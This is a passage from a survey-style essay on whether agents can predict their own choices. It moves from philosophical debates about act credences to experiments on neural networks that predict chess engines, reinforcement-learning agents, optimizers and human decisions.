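Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that if deliberating agents had no credences about their own choices, they would have to lack other credences too. Suppose an agent is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that she will worry, he must think there is a 30% chance that he will go to Iraq. So if he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. Nor can he have one about what a twin will choose, if he thinks the twin will choose as he does, or about his own choice next week, if he expects to choose the same way again.

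In these examples, act credences also help people form opinions about everything they think is connected with their choice. Hájek finds it natural to revise such credences during a long deliberation. If someone is choosing between jobs at two universities and one raises its offer by $10,000, she becomes more likely to accept that offer even though she hasn't decided yet. A diner who is still choosing can also judge that he is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and much more likely to have either than a shot of petrol.

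The thesis also requires people to give up credences at odd times. Ann may have a credence of 70% that she will choose a certain option before she starts to deliberate, and 100% once she has decided. The thesis requires her to have no credence in between, although she hasn't learned anything that counts against the one she had. Similarly, someone who knows a great deal about an unnamed person's options and habits may estimate what this person will choose. If he then discovered that he was that person, he would have to give up his estimate.

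*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) replies that such gaps are common. Suppose the detective Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, which she is still thinking over. Reporting that she is 75% sure would be misleading, but she hasn't settled on a new figure. A deliberating agent may similarly have no settled probability for what it will choose.

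The comparison explains why a gap needn't be a disaster for probability theory, but not why there should be one here. Miss Marple has new evidence, whereas Ann may start deliberating just because a waiter has arrived. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and offer a further explanation.

### Looking through the question

If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look out of the window instead of examining your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to a question about the weather. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you have to rely on memory or other evidence about yourself. The philosopher Richard Moran therefore distinguishes two paths to knowing your own mind. On the deliberative path you make up your mind, and on the theoretical path you gather evidence about it.

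Liu and Price apply this distinction to actions. In their example, the owner of a guesthouse asks a guest every morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question is a request for a decision, so she can charge him for the toast if he says yes, while the second is a request for a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it *today*. The second question now just repeats her request for a decision. Liu and Price conclude that deliberation crowds out the theoretical path.

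A similar idea has been traced to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined credences by the gambles a person would choose. If Ann is considering a gamble on rain, a second gamble on whether she will accept the first only changes what she gets by accepting it, and doesn't measure any uncertainty about her choice. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that whether to act is "not … an intellectual problem" for the person deciding, since she can make either answer true.

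Liu and Price think that Ramsey and Joyce mostly differ over words. When Ann begins to favour tea, Joyce describes this as a growing belief that she will have it, while Ramsey would call it a growing intention rather than a belief. Both allow her to ignore evidence about what she usually does, which Joyce calls *evidential autonomy*.

This agreement is narrower than the original thesis. Liu and Price accept that a person can keep a forecast she made before deliberating, and that one may call it a credence. They insist only that consulting it differs from deciding, which Hájek could also accept. Hieronymi's adoption example is harder for them, because the woman has a forecast based on her friend's word and keeps relying on it while she deliberates. Hieronymi thinks she can do this without switching between two points of view. "Will I adopt?" and "Shall I adopt?" are different questions with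 different kinds of reasons, and someone can keep the answer to one in mind while working on the other.

### Planning for one's own failures

Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* takes the middle view that deliberation complicates prediction without ruling it out. She criticizes Hájek for discussing easy choices, such as which wine to drink. Suppose someone who has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. Another person always keeps such resolutions, but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. Vavova argues that the runners shouldn't treat the two figures alike, because sticking to the training is up to the runner and winning the lottery isn't. If the first runner treats her record as something that merely happens to her, she makes a mistake that may cause her to fail.

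Yet Vavova doesn't want the runner to ignore the record. A smoker who knows how often attempts to quit fail can arrange support and avoid quitting at a stressful time. Vavova suggests that the runner might be more confident than the 30% implies, or might treat it as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, but she leaves the details open. Greater confidence is hard to justify, because the 30% comes from earlier resolutions that were also up to the runner, so it already reflects her freedom.

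Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a complete ban on using such forecasts, but proposes a limit on how people may use them. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to reveal a friend's secret eventually, so he reveals it now to impress some popular people, which is clearly wrong. White thinks Pierre could be justified if he instead revealed it now to someone with whom it would do little damage, because he would otherwise let it slip when it would do much more. Pierre uses the same forecast in both cases, but in the first he uses his expected failing to gain something he would have to give up if he were more trustworthy.

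### A cheap forecast

Neither the betting arguments nor the argument from transparency depends on how much computation a forecast takes. Liu and Price imagine that the guest has a phone that can predict whether he will order toast. Even if the phone were fast and always right, he would still have to order. They don't count the phone as part of the agent because it isn't responsible for his decision. An accurate self-predictor that needs little computation therefore wouldn't refute their version of the thesis.

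Even if predicting one's own choice took a lot of computation, that wouldn't support the argument that deliberating rules it out. Liu and Price describe an imaginary creature that makes random choices by unplugging its own processor and tossing it like a coin. It can't estimate the result during the toss because it has nothing to think with. A similar creature that tosses an ordinary coin can. If people can't predict themselves while deciding only because they can't think about two things at the same time, a second processor would solve the problem. But the argument relies on transparency, which is supposed to remain even with a second processor.

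The two paths to self-knowledge take different amounts of work. On the deliberative path, Ann learns what she will do by deciding, so predicting her choice takes exactly as much work as making it. Finding her betting rate in Levi's argument takes the same work, because she has to know that tea is better before she can know that a ticket on tea is worth its full prize. On the theoretical path, she only has to remember what she usually orders.

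The physicist Seth Lloyd, who studied the menu at length and always ordered chile rellenos, is a good test of this argument. Suppose he remembers his habit when he sits down, and puts the chance that he will order them again at 98%. This forecast takes almost no effort, and it is hard to believe that he has to give it up once he opens the menu. But he still has to decide what to order, so the point about transparency survives.

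The argument that act credences are useless depends on how much time and computation deliberation takes. Suppose the menu has 20 dishes and Lloyd needs half a minute to imagine eating each one, so considering them all takes ten minutes. If he trusts his record of ordering the rellenos, he can check whether they are available and whether anything on the menu is new, and then order. This shortcut would help a bounded chooser, but not an agent with unlimited computation.

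Lloyd's record can even help him decide without the bad reasoning that Joyce warns against. If he weighed the whole menu carefully on many earlier visits and chose the rellenos every time, that is evidence that he likes them best. He can then order them because of that evidence, not because there is a 98% chance that he will.

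## Experiments on predicting machine planners

Trained networks are not guaranteed to be accurate on every instance, so the hardness proofs do not settle how well a network can predict a planner's choices on the instances that come up in practice, or how much computation this saves. Chess is a convenient place to measure both, because strong engines search through many continuations before each move and anyone can run an engine to check a prediction.

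### A chess engine's judgments without its search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates.

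The networks are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A network receives a position and one legal move, and gives a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning, without working through any replies or later moves. This is amortized prediction, in which training takes a lot of computation once so that each later prediction takes little.

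| Player | Time per move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 1,525 ms | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 57 ms | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 32 ms | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 9 million parameters | 14.5 ms | 2025 | 88.9% |

The ratings use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for each one the weaker player scores. The largest network trails the engine by 412 points, so it would score about 9% of the points in games between them. To solve a puzzle, a player has to find every move of a winning line. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the networks can't have memorized most of the answers.

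The networks predict the engine's exact choice less often than these results may suggest. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 9 million parameters on a tenth of the games, and it picked the engine's top move in 63% of new positions. Some misses don't matter much, because the second-best move may be nearly as good. When the engine rated several moves equally, the researchers arbitrarily counted one of them as its choice, so even a network with perfect estimates would have missed some.

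A network trained only on the engine's choices, without the engine's estimates for the other moves, did worse and matched the top move 57% of the time. The gap in playing strength remained when both kinds of network were trained on the same number of examples. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a choice alone contains less information than an estimate.

They also varied how long the engine searched. When the engine had 50 milliseconds per move, a small network matched 62.2% of its choices. When the engine had 500 milliseconds, a network of the same size matched 63.0%. The engine searched ten times as long but was no harder to predict with the same amount of computation. The longer search may have changed few of its choices, though.

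### Where the network fails

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that people resign lost games that a program would play on. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who examined the games found that a single tactical blunder explained most of the losses to programs. A predictor can be right nearly all the time and still lose this way. If it blundered on only 1% of its moves, about a third of its 40-move games would contain a blunder.

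The network also has trouble finishing games. It gives every clearly winning move a win probability near 100%, so it may start a five-move checkmate, switch to another, and complete neither. Ruoss and colleagues avoided this by letting Stockfish choose when the five best moves all seemed to be winning. The network's input is only the current position, so it also can't detect repeated positions, although a threefold repetition makes the game a draw.

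Unfamiliar instances cause larger errors. The smallest network's rating fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, although the rules for choosing a good move hardly change.

### Later chess networks

Later networks have come closer to the engines with less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which visits promising moves more often than others and plays the one it has visited most. The new network learned to predict how the search would divide its visits among the moves, so it predicts a planner in the same sense as the Stockfish networks do.

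When the model evaluated every legal move, it reached 2466 points, compared with 2299 for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, while using about a third of that network's computation. When it picked the move it predicted the search would visit most, it reached 2374 points with less than a fiftieth of the computation. The search it had learned from examined 600 positions per move.

Monroe and colleagues point out that no network could predict all of Leela's moves in these games, because the engine plays partly at random and many positions have several best moves. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach when the chooser doesn't always repeat its choices. Low agreement may therefore reflect the planner's randomness as well as the predictor's errors.

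The ratings are uncertain. *CHSM8* (2026) measured the three networks of Ruoss and colleagues against Stockfish and reported ratings of 2403, 2584 and 2505, from the smallest network to the largest, so the middle one rated highest. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games, which would be needed to settle the claim.

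They also argue that predicting a search isn't the best training for playing without one. How a search divides its visits is only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search. The training positions also come from games that an engine played with search, whereas the network alone makes weaker moves that lead to different positions. They therefore continued training Leela's network through self-play without search, which raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 94.9% and left its playing strength the same or slightly higher. This training rewards winning rather than matching the engine's choices, so a network that plays better after it doesn't necessarily predict those choices better.

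Search still makes a large difference. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose network plays at 1,658 points alone and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A network that could foresee every move of the deep search would play as well as the search does, by Vinge's argument about better players, but none of these networks comes close to doing that.

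### Reading a plan or simulating the agent

The chess networks predict one move from the position alone. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict an agent's next five actions, and gave some predictors extra information. The agents had learned by trial and reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The character can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

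Two of the four agents plan explicitly with a world model, a learned simulator of the game. MuZero runs a tree search in its world model, and Thinker has learned for itself how to use its model. DRC has no world model, but it behaves as if it planned, and it solves more levels when given more time to compute. IMPALA reacts to the current position and shows no sign of planning.

Chung and colleagues compared two ways of giving the predictor extra information. With the inner-state method, the predictor sees part of the computation behind the agent's current action. For MuZero, this is the line of play that its search visited most. For DRC and IMPALA, it is the activity of some artificial neurons. With the simulation method, the predictor sees what the agent does over five steps in a world model.

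| Agent | Effect of seeing the inner state | Effect of simulating the agent |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Large gain, from 40% to 87% | Not tested |
| Thinker | Large gain | Not tested |
| DRC | Moderate gain | Better than seeing the explicit planners' plans |
| IMPALA | Moderate gain | Better than seeing the explicit planners' plans |

The percentages show how often the predictor got all five actions right after training on 50,000 steps of play. If errors at each step were independent, the 40% achieved without the plan would correspond to getting about 83% of single actions right. With the plan, the corresponding figure is 97%. The plan doesn't fully determine the actions, because MuZero searches again before each one and may choose a different action from the one it planned.

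Both methods rely on the agent's own computation. A simulation re-runs the agent, and a plan is the result of optimizing that the agent has already done. For an observer with access to the plan, reading it still takes much less computation than re-running the agent. MuZero runs 100 simulations per search, so re-running it for five actions would take five such searches, while the plan is already available from its current search. Only the results for the predictor without extra information show how well one can predict the agent without using its computation, and for MuZero that predictor was wrong more often than right.

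Chung and colleagues also predicted whether the character would step on a certain blue square within five moves. The plans of MuZero and Thinker helped, but the neurons of DRC and IMPALA didn't. These last two agents may ignore the blue square because it has no effect on the reward, whereas the world models had been trained to reproduce everything on the screen.

### When the world model is wrong

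Simulation worked so well because the world model was almost perfect. Chung and colleagues then made an accurate model harder to learn by using a much smaller network for it, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displaying the character slightly away from its true position. The small model sometimes predicted that the character could push a box through a wall, and it lost track of the blue square.

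An inaccurate model of the game generally harmed predictions of actions less when they relied on the plans of MuZero and Thinker than when they relied on simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can make a useful plan without forecasting every detail of the game. MuZero's search, for instance, needs good estimates of reward more than accurate pictures. An agent in a faulty simulation, however, encounters situations that it never met in training, and may behave differently than it would in the real game. Neither method was consistently better for predictions about the blue square, because a correct list of actions doesn't help much if the model is wrong about where they lead.

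Simulation is the better choice for predicting agents without explicit plans if the observer has an accurate simulator. When the agent makes explicit plans and the simulator is poor, reading the plan is safer. These findings come from a single game and four training methods, and Chung and colleagues didn't test both simulation and plan-reading on the same explicit planner.

### Integer programs that repeat

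Firms often solve nearly the same optimization problem repeatedly with slightly different numbers, and a few solutions may cover almost every case. Suppose someone chooses from items A to D to pack the bag every day, and the limit is always between 10 and 13. If the exact optimizer breaks the tie between B and C in favour of B, it packs B and C when the limit is 10, and A and B at every other limit. Predicting its choice then only requires checking whether the limit is above 10.

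Dimitris Bertsimas and Bartolomeo Stellato apply this idea to much larger problems in *Online Mixed-Integer Optimization in Milliseconds* (2022). In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value. Bertsimas and Stellato solve many instances in advance and record a "strategy" for each, made up of the values of the whole-number variables and a list of the limits that the solution reaches exactly. A neural network then learns to predict the strategy from the numbers in the instance. Given the strategy, a computer can quickly find the remaining variables by solving a system of linear equations.

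The experiments covered managing the energy of a fuel cell, choosing a portfolio with a limited number of investments, and steering a vehicle around obstacles. The method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. A wrong strategy can give a solution that is suboptimal or violates a constraint, so the method tries several of the most probable strategies and keeps the best result.

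The network can predict only strategies that occurred in training. To judge whether they have solved enough instances, Bertsimas and Stellato estimate the probability that the next instance will need a new strategy. They use a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, in which this probability is roughly the share of past instances whose strategy has occurred only once. If 20 of 1,000 instances have a strategy that no other instance shares, the estimate is 2%. The method works only if future instances resemble past ones, so someone who chose difficult instances on purpose could make the network fail far more often.

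### When a predictor pays for itself

Let S be the cost of one search, c the cost of one prediction, and T the cost of training. Each prediction saves S − c, so the predictor has paid for itself after

$$n=\frac{T}{S-c}$$

choices.

In the chess experiment, labelling the positions took 8,864 days of engine time, or about 766 million seconds. The engine takes 1.525 seconds per move and the largest network takes 0.057 seconds, so each prediction saves 1.468 seconds. The network would have to predict about 522 million moves to save as much time as the labelling took. This excludes the training of the network itself, for which Ruoss and colleagues used 128 specialized processors.

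This is close to the 530 million positions in the training data because the labels came from running the optimizer. If training a predictor requires running the optimizer on N instances, T is at least N × S, and the predictor can't break even until it has made more than N predictions. (The figure for chess is slightly lower than 530 million because Ruoss and colleagues measured the engine's 1.525 seconds on opening positions, whereas labelling took about 1.44 seconds per position on average.) Amortized prediction thus does most of the optimizing in advance, and saves work only if the predictor handles many more instances than it learned from.

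The labels may already exist, though. Monroe and colleagues trained on games that Leela had played for another purpose, and a firm that has solved its scheduling problem every morning for years already has a set of examples. When they do, T includes only training the network.

The formula also treats wrong predictions the same as right ones. If a share e of the predictions are wrong and each error causes a loss L, the average saving falls to S − c − eL. For the small network that matched 63% of the engine's choices, e is 0.37, and the saving is about 1.5 seconds per move before errors are counted. If the average error were equivalent to losing five seconds of engine time, the network would lose more time than it saved, however many moves it predicted.

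Someone who wants good moves rather than predictions of this engine should also compare the network with other planners. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela, searching with 400 simulations, took 116 milliseconds per move and had a rating of 2858. Replacing it with the largest network trained to predict Stockfish would save only 59 milliseconds per move, so it would take about 13 billion moves to make up for the time spent computing the labels, and the moves would be much worse.

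### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that predicts a planner's choices could work by recognizing patterns, or it could have learned to do some planning itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for planning inside one of Leela's networks in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network had learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, and the researchers studied it without any search.

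In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 before it chooses the knight move. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so researchers can test this by replacing the numbers for h4 with those from a slightly altered position.

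Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for the square of the player's second move in 22,500 puzzles. On average, this reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. They did the same with the other squares, except the first move's square and the one they had altered in the puzzle. The most influential of these had an effect equivalent only to a fall from 50% to 37%.

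They then found a part of the network that often passes information from the later move's square to the first move's square, through a single number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They also trained a simple program to read the player's later move from the network's internal numbers. The program was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

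Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't, so their results don't show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also studied only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas an engine compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network compares alternative lines of play. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh counting both players' moves, but these were weak and depended strongly on the type of position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer Leela network and found that it works out its two leading moves largely in parallel. On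 average, only 7% of the internal features that mattered most for either move mattered for both.

### Solutions that the network finds and then discards

Look-ahead doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the network Jenner and colleagues had studied would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final layer chose a different one. About 46% of these puzzles end in checkmate, half of them within two of the player's own moves.

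The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network's last layers replaced them with quieter, safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers to weaken this preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

A search would have put nearly all its weight on the winning move in these positions, so the network also failed to predict the search. A safe move is usually a good prediction of what a strong engine will play, but here the network's general tendency to favor safe moves outweighed the information it had computed about the particular position. Training for average accuracy can produce this error because positions that require a sacrifice are rare.

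These networks' plans are also short. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that learned to play Sokoban and plans how to move the boxes. On a large level, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. Strengthening certain connections extended the plans, and it then solved the level.

The chess experiments support the view that a good predictor of a planner may do some planning, but can do far less than the planner. Leela's network makes one pass through a fixed number of layers, whereas the search it imitates evaluates hundreds of positions. Nobody has shown that the networks of Ruoss and colleagues look ahead too, although Jenner and colleagues consider it possible because those networks are similar to Leela's in design and strength.

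### Predicting weeks of thought

Some people who work on AI safety argue that predicting the result of longer reasoning requires planning. Suppose a predictor has to foresee what a mathematician will have found after two weeks of work on a hard problem. The mathematician breaks the problem into parts and keeps deciding what to think about next. The predictor probably has to break the problem into parts too, though not necessarily the same ones, and it will waste computation if it chooses unhelpful parts. To predict well, it must be about as good as the mathematician at deciding what to think about. The argument is weaker for a question the mathematician can answer in a minute, where recognizing patterns may be enough.

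Others reply that a model far simpler than a brain can predict much of what people do. A general learning system can learn to forecast the weather without built-in knowledge of weather, and the same may be true of planning. Some planning about which calculations to run may help, but a simple learned rule could be enough for that. For example, a forecaster might use one network to decide which detailed weather simulations are worth running.

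The disagreement is partly about whether designers have to build planning into a predictor or whether it can arise in training. The look-ahead in Leela's network shows that it can, at least for a few moves, but we can't infer from this how much planning a two-week forecast would need. Stockfish was no harder to predict when it searched ten times longer, which is some evidence for the optimists, but half a second per move is short, and the forecast was only of a single move. Predicting the mathematician's final proof is more like predicting the whole packing in the bag problem than answering a yes-or-no question about one item, because anyone who predicts the whole proof has solved the problem. A record of earlier attempts may be enough to predict that the mathematician will still be stuck in two weeks.

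A predictor that learns to plan well may still be poor at working out which goal the person has. Its forecasts would then be right when it guessed the goal correctly, but otherwise it would produce a competent plan for something the person doesn't want.

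## Laboratory experiments on predicting human choices

People often miss the best option in a hard problem, so solving the problem exactly can be a poor way to predict their choices. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) asked 20 people to pack each of eight bags twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. Each bag came with 10 to 12 items, according to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, and participants earned more the closer their packing came to the best possible value.

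The participants found the best packing in 37.4% of attempts, ranging from 74.4% on the easiest bag to 2.7% on the hardest. A computer can find the best packing of 12 items almost instantly by checking all 4,096 subsets, but a predictor that always predicted this packing would have been wrong about these people nearly two thirds of the time.

The value they reached was much easier to predict. On average it was 97.4% of the best possible value, compared with 85.3% if the bags had been filled at random. The average for each bag was between 95.8% and 99.0%. People came closer to the best value on the bags where they found the best packing least often. As with items A to D, a packing can be nearly as good as the best one and share no items with it.

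### What made a bag hard for people

Murawski and Bossaerts measured how hard a bag is to pack optimally using a number called Sahni-k. It is the smallest number of items that one must choose correctly at the start so that the rule of thumb, packing by value per unit of weight, completes the best packing. For items A to D and a limit of 10, the best packing is B and C, which the rule misses on its own. If we put B in first, the rule adds C, so k is 1. At a limit of 8, the rule finds the best packing on its own, so k is 0.

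People succeeded less often when k was higher, as an earlier study with 124 participants had also found. But nobody can calculate k without knowing the best packing, so using k to predict human error requires solving the problem first. Other predictors take less computation. People also did worse when there were more items, and when the heavy items were also the valuable ones, which makes the values per unit of weight hard to tell apart.

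People also tended to follow the rule of thumb in their first few steps. They rarely removed a wrong item they had packed early, so the first full bag they tried strongly influenced how close they came to the best packing.

After that, their searches differed. On average, one person looked at 3.6% of the possible sets of items, while all 20 together covered 42.1%. They also searched longer and more successfully than the rule of thumb would, so a predictor that re-ran the rule would often name the wrong packing. People didn't reliably repeat their own choices either. Of those who found the best packing on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second attempt at the same bag.

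### Two pairs of gambles

Most experiments on predicting choices use problems in which optimizing takes one line of arithmetic. In 1979, for example, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between an 80% chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds and 3,000 pounds for sure. The expected value of a gamble is each prize multiplied by its probability, added up, so this gamble is worth 3,200 pounds. Someone who maximizes expected value would take it, but 80% of the people asked took the sure amount.

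Their prospect theory explains this by changing both the prizes and the probabilities. With the values they estimated in 1992, a gain of x dollars feels like $x^{0.88}$, and a probability p counts as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61}+(1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

An 80% chance then counts as only 61%, while certainty still counts as 100%. The theory also has to explain why most people preferred the larger prize when Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four.

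| Option | Expected value | Value in prospect theory | Share of people who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $40 | 32 | 15.6 | 20% |
| $30 for sure | 30 | 19.9 | 80% |
| 20% chance of $40 | 8 | 6.7 | 65% |
| 25% chance of $30 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 35% |

A shortcut called the priority heuristic gets both pairs right without multiplication. It first compares the worst outcomes, and picks the option with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of the worst outcomes, and picks the option with the lower one if they differ by at least 10 percentage points. If they don't, it picks the option with the larger top prize. In the first pair the worst outcomes are $0 and $30, so the heuristic picks the $30. In the second pair both are $0, with probabilities of 80% and 75%, so it compares the top prizes and picks the $40.

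The same heuristic implies that people would take $10 for sure over a 99% chance of $40, which hardly anyone would. A theory can therefore fit the problems its inventors had in mind and fail badly on others.

### Predicting choices nobody has seen yet

Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues organized competitions to test theories on new problems. Before seeing the results, entrants submitted programs that predicted how often people would choose each option. In the first competition, published in 2017, variants of a model called BEAST did very well. BEAST combines an option's expected value with a few imagined outcomes, some of which are biased, for instance towards the worst case. Relying on a few outcomes makes rare events easy to overlook. Someone who imagines five draws from a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster will see no disaster 95% of the time.

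In a later competition, the best predictions came from machine-learning programs that used the forecasts of such behavioural models as part of their input. Both learning from data and using these forecasts improved the predictions.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) then collected people's choices in about 13,000 gamble problems, far more than earlier researchers had, and trained a neural network on them. Oh and Gobet (2026) summarize the results in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It reproduced prospect theory's S-shaped curve for gains and losses without being given it, but it also showed that the value people place on a prize depends on the other prizes and probabilities on offer, in ways no theory had described.

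### How noise makes prediction easier and less accurate

Suppose one gamble is worth ten cents more to Ann than another. An exact optimizer always takes the better one, so a predictor has to calculate both values to within ten cents. Many models of human choice instead assume that people pick the better option with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where d is its lead in dollars and β measures how consistent the person is. If β is 0.5, Ann takes the better gamble 51% of the time when it leads by ten cents and 88% of the time when it leads by four dollars. A predictor can now ignore the ten cents, because a forecast of 50% is almost exactly right. But nobody can name her choice correctly more than 51% of the time, however much computation they use.

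This inconsistency sets the noise ceiling, which researchers can estimate by asking people the same question twice. If Ann has an 80% chance of choosing the sure $30 each time, independently, her two answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Conversely, if her answers agree 68% of the time, the best predictor of a single answer is right 80% of the time. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will look more consistent than she is.

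Another way to estimate the ceiling is to train a flexible network on enough data that it learns nearly every predictable pattern in people's choices. Oh and Gobet mention that other researchers trained a network on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of 4-in-a-row and used it to find systematic errors in a model of how people search ahead in the game. This method can underestimate the ceiling but can overestimate it only by chance, since anything a network predicts correctly in new data must be predictable.

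The highest possible accuracy also depends on what the predictor knows. If 80% of people take the sure $30, a predictor who knows nothing else about them can be right at most 80% of the time. But the variation may come from stable differences between people rather than noise. If each person would make the same choice again, a predictor with a record of their earlier choices could be right every time.

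Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan use the ceiling to measure the *completeness* of a theory, which is the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

Each E is an average prediction error. If guessing is wrong 50% of the time, a theory 26% and the best possible predictor 20%, the theory's completeness is 24/30, or 80%, even though it mispredicts about a quarter of the choices. By this measure, prospect theory captured about 95% of the predictable variation in the prices people put on a set of simple lotteries. But it missed regularities in Peterson's data, which suggests that a theory can be nearly complete for one set of problems and much less complete for a more varied set.

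### First moves in games

A player who meets an opponent for the first time has no record to learn from. In this game, each player chooses without seeing the other's move:

| | Ben plays left | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays top | Ann gets 8, Ben gets 2 | Ann gets 2, Ben gets 5 |
| Ann plays bottom | Ann gets 3, Ben gets 3 | Ann gets 4, Ben gets 4 |

Ben does better with right whatever Ann does. If Ann works this out, she plays bottom and gets 4. Bottom and right is the game's only Nash equilibrium. But many people don't consider the other player's payoffs on their first move. If Ann treats left and right as equally likely, top is worth 5 on average and bottom 3.5, so she plays top. Game theorists call this level-1 reasoning. Someone who expects a level-1 opponent is using level-2 reasoning. Predicting a level-1 player takes less work than finding an equilibrium, since one only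 has to average the payoffs in each row, but it is hard to know which level a person will use.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 first moves in over 2,400 such games and trained a neural network on them. The network predicted people's moves better than the leading theories did. One reason, as Oh and Gobet note, is that those theories treat people's sophistication as fixed, whereas the players reasoned further in some games than in others. Complicated payoffs made them worse at predicting the opponent's move and at responding to it.

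### Sixteen bits of memory

A very small machine can predict people's choices when they play a game repeatedly. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies against his colleagues, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version. Both machines won more than half the time against most people.

Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost the round before last, had then kept or changed their choice, and had won or lost the last round. For each situation it stored two bits. The first recorded whether the player had kept or changed their choice the last time the situation arose, and the second recorded whether they had done the same thing the time before. If they had, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it played at random.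 For example, if a player had lost, changed and lost again, and had changed once more the previous two times this happened, the machine predicted another change.

The machine's memory is 16 bits, and it predicts by looking up two of them. Nobody can beat a player who tosses a fair coin, but people who try to be random fall into habits. Foster and Young's theorem that rational players can fail to predict each other applies to exact optimizers, so it doesn't cover these people. A player who knew how the machine worked could exploit it by building up a habit and then breaking it. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won.

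### A language model trained on experiments

Shannon's machine predicts people in one game. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and named the collection Psych-101. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the total. Training the new parameters took about five days on one processor.

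They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of two options 50% scores 0.693. The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the experiments offer different numbers of options.

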